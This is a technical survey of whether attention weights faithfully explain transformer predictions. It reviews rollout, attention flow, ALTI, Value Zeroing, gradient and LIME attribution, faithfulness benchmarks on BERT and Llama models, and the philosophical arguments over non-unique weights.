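To find out how much of the original token survives, Brunner and colleagues ran 408 examples from MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, through BERT-base. For each layer, they trained a map from that layer's vectors back to the input vectors. They counted a token as identified if the map's output was closer to that token's input vector than to any other input vector in the same text. With a linear map and cosine similarity, they identified 93% of tokens at the last layer. Random guessing would identify about 2%, since the texts averaged 58 tokens.

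The way BERT encodes a token's identity changes with depth. Without a trained map, BERT's vectors stayed close to their input vectors up to layer 4 and then became steadily harder to match to them. A map trained only on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens in layers 11 and 12.

The input vectors also encode position, so a map could pass the test by recovering a token's position instead of which word it was. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, since earlier work found that BERT loses much of its positional information after layer 3.

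Their other experiment measured how much each input token affects a later vector. For the vector e_j at position j in a given layer, Hidden Token Attribution defines the contribution of input token x_i as

c_ij = ‖∂e_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j/∂x_k‖

The norm measures the overall size of each gradient ∂e_j/∂x_i, and dividing it by the sum of the norms over all input tokens makes the contributions add up to one.

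A token's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the first three layers, a token was always the largest contributor to its own position. By layer 6, another token contributed more at 18% of positions, and at 30% in the last two layers. Most of the mixing was local, and among the other tokens, immediate neighbours contributed the most at every depth, although distant tokens gained influence in later layers.

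A token can contribute only a tenth of a vector, as measured by gradient norms, and still be easy to recover from it. Suppose four tokens are the single numbers x₁ to x₄, and the vector at the first position is (x₁, 3x₂, 3x₃, 3x₄). The gradient norms are 1, 3, 3 and 3, so the first token contributes 10%, but a linear map can recover x₁ exactly by selecting the first entry. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, which leaves room to store a token's identity separately from its context. In a text of 58 tokens, a token that contributes 10.7% also contributes far more than the others do on average, which is 1.6% each.

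We can identify the other three tokens from the example vector just as well, so identifying a token at a position does not mean that the vector represents only that token. This is clearer in decoder models, which generate text from left to right. The inversion algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues works because the vector at position 1 depends only on the first token. The algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary until one produces that vector, then does the same for position 2 with the first token known, and so on. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same problem for last-layer vectors and treats efficient computation as the remaining difficulty, since the answer is unique. But knowing that a vector determines the whole prompt does not show which part of the prompt mattered.

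Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about token identity in *LLMs Explain't*. They tried to use attention to study how language models represent relations such as that between "Labradoodle" and "dog", but gave up after finding that, by the middle layers, the cosine similarity between a token's vector and its original embedding had dropped substantially. They also shuffled token embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the attention heat maps still looked linguistically structured.

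The second finding is a useful warning about plausible heat maps. The first does not show that token identity is lost, because BERT's vectors also drift away from their input vectors, yet a linear map still identifies 93% of the tokens. Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for either attention result and name no model other than BERT, so their results are weak evidence about current decoder models.

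### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input tokens. The first, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. To find how much of an input token reaches a position in a later layer, it multiplies the proportions along each path between them and adds up the products, which is the same as multiplying the layers' attention matrices.

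Because the residual connection also carries each position's own vector forward, rollout averages the attention matrix with the identity matrix:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Usually A is itself an average over all heads in the layer. Consider two tokens and two layers with these weights:

| Layer | Attention weights A | With the residual connection, Â |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.6, 0.4; 0.2, 0.8] | [0.8, 0.2; 0.1, 0.9] |
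| 2 | [0.1, 0.9; 0.5, 0.5] | [0.55, 0.45; 0.25, 0.75] |

In layer 2, the first position puts a raw weight of 0.9 on the second position. Input token 2 can reach the first position by two paths. It can move there in layer 1 and stay, which contributes 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11. It can also stay at the second position in layer 1 and move in layer 2, which contributes 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. Its total share is 0.515, and input token 1 has the remaining 0.485. The second token appears to dominate in a heat map of layer 2, but rollout gives the two tokens almost equal shares.

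Most of this change comes from the residual connection. Multiplying the raw attention matrices would give the second token a share of 0.76. The equal split is a convention rather than a measured property of the model, and Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues call it unjustified in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). If the residual connection carried 90% of the information in each layer, the second token's share would fall from 0.515 to about 0.125.

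### Attention flow

Attention flow treats attention weights as edge capacities, like the widths of pipes. For each input token, it computes the maximum flow between that token and a position in a later layer. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest edge, and paths that share an edge must share its capacity.

In the example, the first token's two paths can carry 0.55 and 0.1, and the second token's can carry 0.2 and 0.45. Both pairs total 0.65, so flow gives the tokens equal scores. The scores add up to 1.3 because flow computes each token's maximum separately. Flow also takes much longer than rollout on long inputs. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computing time by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

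They tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key". They compared the scores for the CLS position with input gradients and with blank-out, which measures how the prediction changes when an unknown-word token replaces a word. The table gives average Spearman correlations over 2,000 sentences.

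| Method | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 1 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

At the last layer, both methods agreed with blank-out far better than the raw weights did. But the raw weights in the first layer, where positions still correspond to single tokens, did almost as well as rollout computed through all six layers. The improvement also nearly disappeared on a pretrained model, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Its last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

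### Flow and Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flow has a theoretical guarantee that raw weights and rollout lack. The Shapley value divides a team's payoff among its players. Each player's value is the average amount by which its arrival raises the payoff, over all possible orders in which the players could join one at a time. A player that never changes the payoff gets zero, and two players with the same effect get equal values.

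The result requires that the players all be positions in the same layer and that the payoff be the total flow through the network. The proof assumes that blocking one position leaves the flow through the others unchanged, so each position adds the same amount to the total regardless of which others are blocked.

*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) showed that this assumption is false. Suppose a later position attends to two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each, and the only edge leading onward from that position has a capacity of 0.5. Either token alone can supply the full 0.5, and both together can supply no more. The tokens are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. But a maximum-flow algorithm may send all the flow through one token, giving them values of 0.5 and 0.

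Metzger and colleagues repaired the result by computing a separate maximum flow for each token and defining the payoff as the sum of those flows. In the example, each token then gets 0.5, and the payoff is 1, twice what the network can carry. The correspondence to Shapley values is trivial, as they acknowledge, because any list of scores consists of Shapley values if the payoff is defined as their sum. This includes raw weights and rollout. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim that no game exists for those two, but this is true only under their additional assumptions about what happens to the attention when a player leaves.

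Even without these problems, the guarantee would concern the flow through a graph of attention weights. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that this flow, the payoff, does not reflect whether the prediction is correct. Dividing the flow fairly also does not show that it represents how the model reached its prediction.

### What the attention graph leaves out

Rollout and flow do not use the vectors that the attention weights multiply. They therefore count a large weight on a short value vector in full, although the norm-based measure and contribution weights would discount it. They also add up contributions that cancel each other in the model. Averaging the heads hides their different roles, and neither method accounts for the feed-forward networks. Abnar and Zuidema suggested using effective attention instead of raw weights, but effective weights can be negative, and flow uses weights as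 capacities, which cannot be negative.

Causal masks create another problem because the first position can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there in all the layers below. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that, with a causal mask, the context of every token converges exponentially towards the first token as depth increases. Limiting attention to a sliding window slows the convergence but does not prevent it.

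Attention sinks make this worse for rollout. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives about 0.7 of the attention on average. If every later position gave it 0.7 of its attention in each of 32 layers, rollout would transfer 35% of the remaining share to it per layer. All the other tokens together would end up with about a millionth, whatever the prompt. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a mask and warned that decoders would need a correction for how many positions each token can reach. Metzger and colleagues introduced such a correction for attention flow, designed so that all tokens score the same if all the weights are equal. It corrects for the shape of the mask, but not for a sink the model has learned.

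### ALTI

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) keeps rollout's multiplication but replaces the attention weights with measured contributions. Its method, ALTI, writes the output y_i of an attention block as the sum of a constant and one vector y_ij for each position j. These vectors include the value vectors of all heads, the output projections and the normalisation. The vector y_ii also includes the residual connection, so no equal split between attention and the residual connection has to be assumed.

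A position counts as contributing more if its vector is closer to the output:

c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖ − ‖y_i − y_ij‖), scaled so that each row sums to one

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of absolute values, which is less sensitive to a few unusually large entries than Euclidean length is. Suppose the output is (2, 1). If its parts are (2, 0) and (0, 1), they score 2 and 1, which gives them shares of two thirds and one third. If its parts are (3, 0) and (−1, 1), they score 1 and 0, so the second part has a share of zero even though it supplies the whole second entry.

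Ferrando and colleagues used two deletion tests. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the predicted class's probability after deleting the highest-scoring tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those tokens, so lower is better. The table gives comprehensiveness and then sufficiency for BERT. GlobEnc applies rollout to the lengths of the vectors y_ij, with an extra normalisation step. Integrated gradients adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one.

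| Dataset | Rollout | GlobEnc | Integrated gradients | ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.317 / 0.044 |
| Yelp | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.255 / 0.022 |
| IMDB | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.308 / 0.031 |
| Verb agreement | 0.108 / 0.292 | 0.251 / 0.178 | 0.315 / 0.171 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

ALTI did best on every dataset, and rollout did worst on nearly all of them. (A second table in the paper gives ALTI's comprehensiveness on Yelp as 0.221, which would still be the highest.) The measure of contribution had a large effect. With the same multiplication across layers, comprehensiveness on SST-2 was 0.300 when Ferrando and colleagues used distance to the output with ordinary lengths, and 0.134 when they used the length of each y_ij.

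ALTI's explanations also varied less than those of gradient methods across ten BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Ferrando and colleagues count this as robustness, but models with different seeds may reach the same prediction in different ways, and a faithful method should then give different explanations. ALTI also stops before the classifier and gives one set of scores for the final CLS vector, so it cannot separate evidence for a positive review from evidence for a negative one.

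### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues objected that ALTI still omits the feed-forward network, which can change the vectors considerably. Their method, Value Zeroing, scores position j's contribution to position i by setting j's value vector to zero in every head and rerunning the whole layer. The score is the cosine distance between the new output at i and the original. Unlike deleting the token, this leaves the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights, unchanged.

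The test of Value Zeroing used sentences where one cue word determines the form of a masked word. In "The pictures of Martha [do] not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" determines the masked "do". In all layers of BERT, Value Zeroing put more of its score on the cue word than the other measures of mixing did. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores.

They also compared the scores with blank-out to test whether the scores were faithful as well as plausible. They multiplied each method's layer scores, as in rollout, to get a score for the whole model. The Spearman correlation between their scores and blank-out was 0.26 for pretrained BERT and 0.31 after fine-tuning. The correlations were 0.17 and 0.19 for ALTI, and −0.10 and −0.07 for the raw weights, which this procedure turns into ordinary rollout.

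Rollout scores had a correlation of 0.71 with blank-out scores in Abnar and Zuidema's test, which was also about grammatical number. Their model was small and trained only for that task. For BERT, attention-based scores tended to favour the CLS token, which played little part in this test. Rollout's success on one small transformer was evidently a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

Mohebbi and colleagues also found that Value Zeroing put more weight on the cue word in layers from which a separate classifier could more easily read the correct number. The correlation across layers was 0.65 before fine-tuning and 0.64 after. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because BERT has only 12 layers and the classifier improved steadily with depth, so any score that rises with depth would correlate with it.

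Value Zeroing leaves the residual connection intact, so it can understate how much a position relies on its own earlier vector. Its scores for the whole model also rely on rollout's assumption that contributions multiply from layer to layer. The best correlation in the comparison is still low, at 0.31, and the paper notes that there is no gold standard for what happens inside a model.

### Tests on current language models

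Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared attribution methods on Llama and Mistral models. An existing test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, so a method that gives high scores to many tokens keeps more of the text and gets better results. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept an expected 80 words and raw attention kept 17, and the random scores were rated more faithful. To correct this, Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that all methods keep the same expected share of tokens.

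The table gives their results for four kinds of score. For the two smaller models, they deleted or restored tokens in order of score and recorded how often the model's answer differed from its original one. For Llama-3.1-70B, they used the corrected random test. An upward arrow means higher is better.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B, deleting ↑ | Llama-3.1-8B, restoring ↓ | Mistral-7B, deleting ↑ | Mistral-7B, restoring ↓ | Llama-3.1-70B, removing ↑ | Llama-3.1-70B, keeping ↑ |
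|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.143 | 0.416 | 0.619 |
| Input × gradient | 0.265 | 0.144 | 0.260 | 0.143 | 0.372 | 0.595 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.593 |
| Random | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 | 0.377 | 0.510 |

Raw attention in the last layer beat random scores in every column and roughly matched or beat the gradient method. This is surprising if mixing makes late-layer weights uninformative about the input. But if mixing in these models is mostly local, as it is in BERT, weight on a late position may still indicate roughly the right phrase in the input. Value Zeroing had no consistent advantage over attention, although it took 45 seconds per IMDB review on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.3 seconds for attention.

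Huang and Chan did not test rollout, flow or ALTI, so these results do not show whether tracing attention through the layers would help. On the 8B and 7B models, most methods beat random scores in the corrected test only when the expected share of tokens was above one half, which casts doubt on whether they can find a few decisive words. Several methods consistently beat attention when Huang and Chan held the model's attention weights fixed while removing tokens. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention and had the best average in the removal test, but they chose how many layers it uses for each dataset using the same measures they reported.

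Whether attention or gradients give the more faithful explanation may also depend on the language and the model. *ICE* (2026) reports faithfulness scores of 59.6% for attention and 73.4% for gradients with LFM2 in French, but 82.7% for attention and 80.4% for gradients with Qwen in German. In all six languages tested, the results also depended on how the researchers altered the text.

Two models with similar attention patterns may rely on different words. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when an open model can stand in for a closed one, found that models' attention scores agreed strongly, but the effects of removing parts of the input agreed much less. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) address another weakness of raw attention, that heads differ in their roles and usefulness. They argue that an attribution method may have to account for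 these differences, which rollout usually averages away.

### Tracing an answer through the model's own text

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, information from the prompt also reaches the answer through that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) extends the idea of rollout to these steps. Its framework, CAGE, scores the influence of every earlier sentence on each generated one, sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to sum to one. It then multiplies the scaled scores along each path back to the prompt.

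Suppose a model's answer depends 10% on prompt sentence 1, 30% on prompt sentence 2 and 60% on a reasoning step. If that step depends 80% on sentence 1 and 20% on sentence 2, sentence 1's total share is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58. A method that counts only direct influence would rank sentence 2 above sentence 1.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models by deleting prompt sentences, starting with the highest-scoring ones. They measured the area under the curve of the original output's probability as sentences were deleted, so lower is better. For Llama 3 8B on multi-step questions, CAGE lowered this area from 0.470 to 0.418 with scores that multiply attention by integrated gradients, and from 0.341 to 0.307 with scores obtained by replacing sentences. Tracing the intermediate steps helped in every such comparison they ran.

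The gap between the two kinds of score is harder to interpret because the replacement method and the test both substitute end-of-sequence tokens for sentences, so they partly measure the same thing. In a different test, Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into school mathematics problems and checked how evenly the scores covered the relevant ones. With CAGE, the attention-based scores did better than replacement on the 3B Llama model (0.621 against 0.420) but much worse on the 8B model (0.153 against 0.437). The inserted sentences all read "Unrelated sentence.", which is easier to ignore than a misleading detail in a real problem.

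## Whether weights that are not unique can still explain

The case against attention weights as explanations often starts from the fact that other weights would have done just as well. Written out, the argument is short:

1. For a long enough input, many other sets of weights would have given this head the same output.
2. A set of weights explains an output only if no other set would have given the same output.
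3. These weights therefore do not explain the output.

Brunner and colleagues proved the first premise, so the argument depends on the second. Jain and Wallace relied on a similar premise about predictions, which Wiegreffe and Pinter call exclusivity. Two ideas can make the second premise seem plausible. One is that nobody can work out the weights from the output. The other is that an explanation must name something that made a difference, and replacing one set of weights with an equivalent set makes no difference.

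### Where a head reads

Anyone who runs a transformer can print its attention weights, so they don't have to be inferred from the output, the way a statistician infers hidden parameters from results. Each head computes its weights before it produces any output, and for a given text the model has only one set, even if other sets would have given the same output.

Uniqueness matters more when researchers have to guess at the explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched for every part of the network that could compute XOR alone, and for every consistent way to interpret each part's neurons as logic gates. They found 85 such parts with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. Most of these are conflicting hypotheses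 about how the network works, and researchers cannot choose between them using the usual criteria. They don't have to choose between possible rows of attention weights, because they can read the row the model used.

Causes can explain a result even when they cannot be inferred from it. A candidate's total of 412 votes could have come from a different 412 people, but the people who voted for the candidate still explain the total. Similarly, if a head averages the values 1, 2 and 3 with the weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the weights (0.45, 0, 0.55) would give the same output of 2.1. The second set of weights is still a false description of this head, because the middle token contributed 1.0 to the output, not zero.

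*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the search for explanations that are, among other things, causal-mechanistic and "ontic", meaning that they cite things that really exist. The weights a head computed meet the ontic condition, unlike the alternatives it never computed.

One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's two related objections to Jain and Wallace is that attention weights cannot be treated separately from the component that computes them. That component was trained together with the rest of the model, so weights that a researcher inserts by hand do not come from the model. This is a good objection to alternative weights that only keep the prediction similar. It is weaker against the alternatives of Brunner and colleagues, which leave every later step of the computation exactly the same. The only objection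 left in that case is that the model did not compute these weights, and perhaps could not have.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection is that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second one does not make the first false. This is convincing when the explanations answer different questions. But two heat maps of the same head give conflicting weights for the same average, and it is simpler to reply that the head's own weights are right and the others are wrong. They also limit their objection to cases where an explanation only has to be a plausible rationale. They accept that very different weights with the same prediction are a real problem for anyone who wants to understand how the model gets from input to prediction.

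### What would change the prediction

Naim and Asher start from the other idea, that an explanation must name something that made a difference. In their definition, a property of an input faithfully explains a prediction if the input has the property and the prediction would have been different without it. They therefore require weights to be identifiable, meaning that different weights should lead to different predictions, apart from small numerical variations.

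That requirement is much stronger than the definition. Suppose the pass mark in an exam is 50. A student who scores 80 passes because of that score, since a 40 would have meant failing. A 90 would also have been a pass, but the 80 still explains the result. A counterfactual explanation requires only that some relevant change would alter the outcome, even if many others would not.

For attention, we therefore have to say which change in the weights is relevant. With the values 1, 2 and 3, moving 0.1 of weight from the middle token to the third raises the output from 2.1 to 2.2, while moving 0.2 from the middle token, 0.1 to each neighbour, leaves it at 2.1. In a head of dimension 128 with 8,000 visible tokens, a random change that keeps the sum of the weights at one would almost always alter the output, but on average only about 1.6% of the change's squared length would lie in directions that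 have any effect. Naim and Asher acknowledge that a counterfactual requires choosing a range of alternatives and a measure of how similar they are to the actual case, and that some choices support no interesting counterfactuals.

They also raise a hard case for their own account, a film review with several passages, each enough for a favourable verdict. They call this causal overdetermination and acknowledge that it may be harmless in text classification. For example, suppose a classifier's score is the weighted average of one number per word, and a review is positive if the score is above 1. The words "brilliant", "moving" and "superb" each have the value 4, and all other words have 0. The weights are 0.6 on "brilliant", 0.1 on each of the other two and 0.2 on the rest of the review. Removing a word scales up the remaining weights so that they sum to one.

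| Change | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | Positive |
| Exchange the weights of "brilliant" and "moving" | 3.2 | Positive |
| Remove "moving" | 3.1 | Positive |
| Remove "brilliant" | 2.0 | Positive |
| Remove "brilliant" and "superb" | 1.3 | Positive |
| Remove all three | 0 | Negative |

Removing just one of these words would not have changed the prediction, so on the counterfactual account no single word explains it. The three words of praise together do, because the prediction would not have been positive without them. The heat map correctly shows that the head drew mostly on "brilliant" and that removing this word lowers the score most. It does not show that "moving" alone would have been enough for a positive prediction, which someone trying to reverse the prediction needs to know.

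Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, doubt that attention weights can provide causal explanations. They apply the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, in which a cause explains an effect if changing the cause would change the effect while the other relevant variables stay fixed. They argue that a neural network does not permit such a "surgical" change, because attention depends on the layers before it. They recommend looking for non-causal explanations instead, such as mathematical ones.

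This conclusion seems too strong. Researchers can overwrite a head's weights without changing its value vectors, as Jain and Wallace did. Any later changes in the model then result from the change in the head's output. This tests the weights because it separates them from their usual causes. But it shows only the effect of the weights, not the effect of a word, because changing a word would also change the value vectors.

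### Which words mattered

Bastings and Filippova recommend input-attribution (saliency) methods for this last question. They assume the person asking is a developer who needs a faithful answer, and they see no argument for using attention for that purpose. They also reject convenience as a reason, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the model. They find it ironic that researchers check attention against gradients, because anyone who trusts gradients enough to use them as the standard could use them as the explanation.

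An experiment on film reviews supports the distinction between where a model places its attention and which words mattered to its prediction. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained on reviews to which the meaningless tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" had been added. The model computed its attention weights from the whole review but could place them only on these four tokens and the first five words. In one version, it placed 68.0% of the weight on "A" for positive reviews and 93.4% on the other three letters for negative reviews. The component that computes the weights had evidently detected the sentiment and encoded it in which letters received the weight.

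The weights here were almost certainly identifiable, because there were only nine positions and the word vectors had far more than nine dimensions. The weights also affected the predictions, since moving the weight from "A" to "B" would presumably have reversed many of them. Yet they still do not reveal which words made a review positive. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by first training the later layers with random weights and only then training the attention component, so that the two could not develop such a code together.

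Models can learn similar shortcuts without added letters. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, designed tasks in which one of nine segments determines the label and the other eight are background. One model reached 100% accuracy but gave the relevant segment the largest weight only about 67% of the time. For one of the three classes, it tended to give more weight to background segments, and the classifier had learned to recognise that class from the resulting average.

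A method designed for the right question can still give an inaccurate answer. When a classifier is very confident, small changes to any word may hardly affect its output, so the gradients can be close to zero even for decisive words. Integrated gradients were designed to avoid this problem. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some attribution methods are unreliable, and that one score per word explains a deep network only in a very narrow sense. In Huang and Chan's tests on Llama and Mistral models, last-layer attention was about as faithful as a gradient method, or more faithful.

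### Three explanations of one simple model

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives formulas for the explanations that attention, gradients and LIME (a method based on deleting words) produce for the same classifier. The classifier has one layer of attention heads, without residual connections or a feed-forward network. Each head averages the value vectors using the attention weights for the CLS position. A final linear layer turns the averages into a single score, and the classifier labels the text positive if that score is above zero.

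With one head, let α_t be the attention weight on token t, and s_t the score that the final layer would give to that token's value vector alone. The model's score is

f = Σ α_t s_t

A heat map shows only α_t. With several heads, one has to combine their weights, and averaging them can give a very different map from taking the maximum.

The gradient of f with respect to the token's input vector is

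α_t × [u + ((s_t − f) / √d_k) g]

Here u is the gradient of s_t, and g is the gradient of the dot product between the CLS query and the token's key. The term with u describes how changing the token affects its contribution when its weight is fixed. The term with g describes the effect of the change in weight. More weight on a token raises the model's score only if the token's score is above the current average, which is why s_t − f appears.

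LIME replaces random sets of words with an unknown-word token, runs the model on each altered text and fits a linear formula to the results. The coefficient of each word is its importance. For a long text without repeated words, Lopardo and colleagues prove that the coefficient is approximately

1.5 × (α_t s_t − α′_t s′_t)

where α′_t and s′_t are the weight and score of the unknown-word token at the same position, in a text that consists only of such tokens. In their experiments, the formula closely matched LIME's actual output even when words were repeated.

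Suppose three words in a long review have the following weights and scores, and the unknown-word token has a score of zero.

| Word | Attention weight | Score alone | Weight × score | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.05 | −2 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| film | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| brilliant | 0.02 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Attention ranks "dull" first but doesn't show that it counts against a positive verdict. It also ranks "film" above "brilliant", although "film" contributes nothing. Both errors occur because attention weights leave out s_t, which depends on the value vector and the final layer. In a real example from Lopardo and colleagues, every method marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient × input marked it as negative. Only attention ranked "popular" highest.

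They conclude that gradients and LIME provide more useful insights than attention weights. Their formulas support this for identifying which words mattered, at least in a one-layer model. But LIME's coefficients depend on the replacement token. A word that contributes exactly as much as that token gets a coefficient of about zero, however much it adds to the score. The formulas also show that attention is relevant, since α_t multiplies the entire gradient. In this model, a token with almost no attention weight has almost no gradient unless the vectors involved are very large. This need not hold in deeper models, because information from a word can reach the output through other positions.

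The formulas also cast doubt on the second premise of the original argument. If the scores s_t are 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.45, 0, 0.55) both give the model a score of 2.1 but divide it differently among the tokens. Gradients and LIME also depend on α_t, so they could explain two models differently even if the models had the same value vectors and the same score for a text. If such differences disqualify attention weights as explanations, the usual replacements, gradients and LIME, are disqualified too.

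### How faithful an explanation has to be

Jacovi and Goldberg trace part of the dispute to the working assumptions behind tests of faithfulness. Jain and Wallace assume that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. This second assumption is doubtful, because two programs can sort every list identically by different procedures, and a faithful description of one would be wrong about the other.

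Their proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree fits attention weights well, because the range of weights that give the same output can be wide or narrow. Researchers could publish these ranges alongside a heat map. A narrow range would show that the output nearly determines the weight. The token could still be unimportant, as the letters in Bai and colleagues' experiment show.

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the debate and finds that whether attention explains a prediction depends partly on the task. It cites Vashishth and colleagues, who found that attention acts much like a gate when a model classifies a single text, but that changing the learned weights significantly reduces performance when a model translates or compares two texts. The survey also distinguishes explaining single decisions from describing a model's general behaviour.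 The heads that track syntax in BERT and GPT-2 are evidence that attention can help describe general behaviour, but most of the dispute is not about that use.

Neely and colleagues compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients and three other methods, and found only slight agreement between any of them. They concluded that agreement between methods should not be used to test an explanation. If they are right, low correlation with gradients is weaker evidence against attention than Jain and Wallace and their critics thought.

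In reply to Bastings and Filippova, Bibal and colleagues argue that models learn attention anyway, so it would be useful if attention could also serve as an explanation, and that the debate has led to better methods. They consider effective attention promising for faithful explanations. But it can be worse than the raw weights at showing which tokens a head drew on, since it may assign weight to a token that contributed nothing.

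Bibal and colleagues also recommend supervised attention, which trains a model to put its weights on the words that people highlight. Several studies found that this improves performance and makes the explanations more acceptable to users. But this training makes heat maps plausible by design, so a separate test is needed to check whether they are also faithful. Bibal and colleagues consider the choice of test an open question, because gradients and LIME, the usual standards of comparison, can themselves be misleading.
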